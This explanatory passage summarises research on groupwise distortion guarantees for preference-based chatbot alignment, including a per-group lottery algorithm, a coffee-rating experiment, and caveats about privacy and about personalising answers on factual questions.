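So far, each of the three goals has been used to choose one lottery for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a chatbot with user accounts often has some information about the person it is answering. If half of all users get utility 1 from a and 0 from b, and the other half the reverse, any lottery used for everyone gives an average utility of 0.5. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give each its favourite, which raises the average to 1 and leaves nobody in a losing minority.

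Their algorithm takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and keeps a lottery for each one. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of that user's groups and updates them after a single comparison. This avoids solving a separate game for every combination of groups. That would also work in principle, but K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, most with very little data. With enough comparisons, the algorithm keeps distortion within D for every group on the list at once, measured against each group's own best fixed lottery. The data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

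A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite and the limit around the reference model allows it. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, D remains the best possible guarantee.

Brodkey and colleagues ran a test with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their algorithm and 1.28 with the ordinary game. Both figures are much smaller than the theoretical bounds, which describe populations constructed to be as misleading as possible.

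Someone still has to choose the groups, and people who don't fit any of them well gain little. The chatbot also needs data on each user's group, both in training and in use, which may mean collecting information that users would rather keep private. Personalisation suits matters of taste, such as coffee, better than questions of fact, where giving each group its preferred answer could confirm its members' mistakes.
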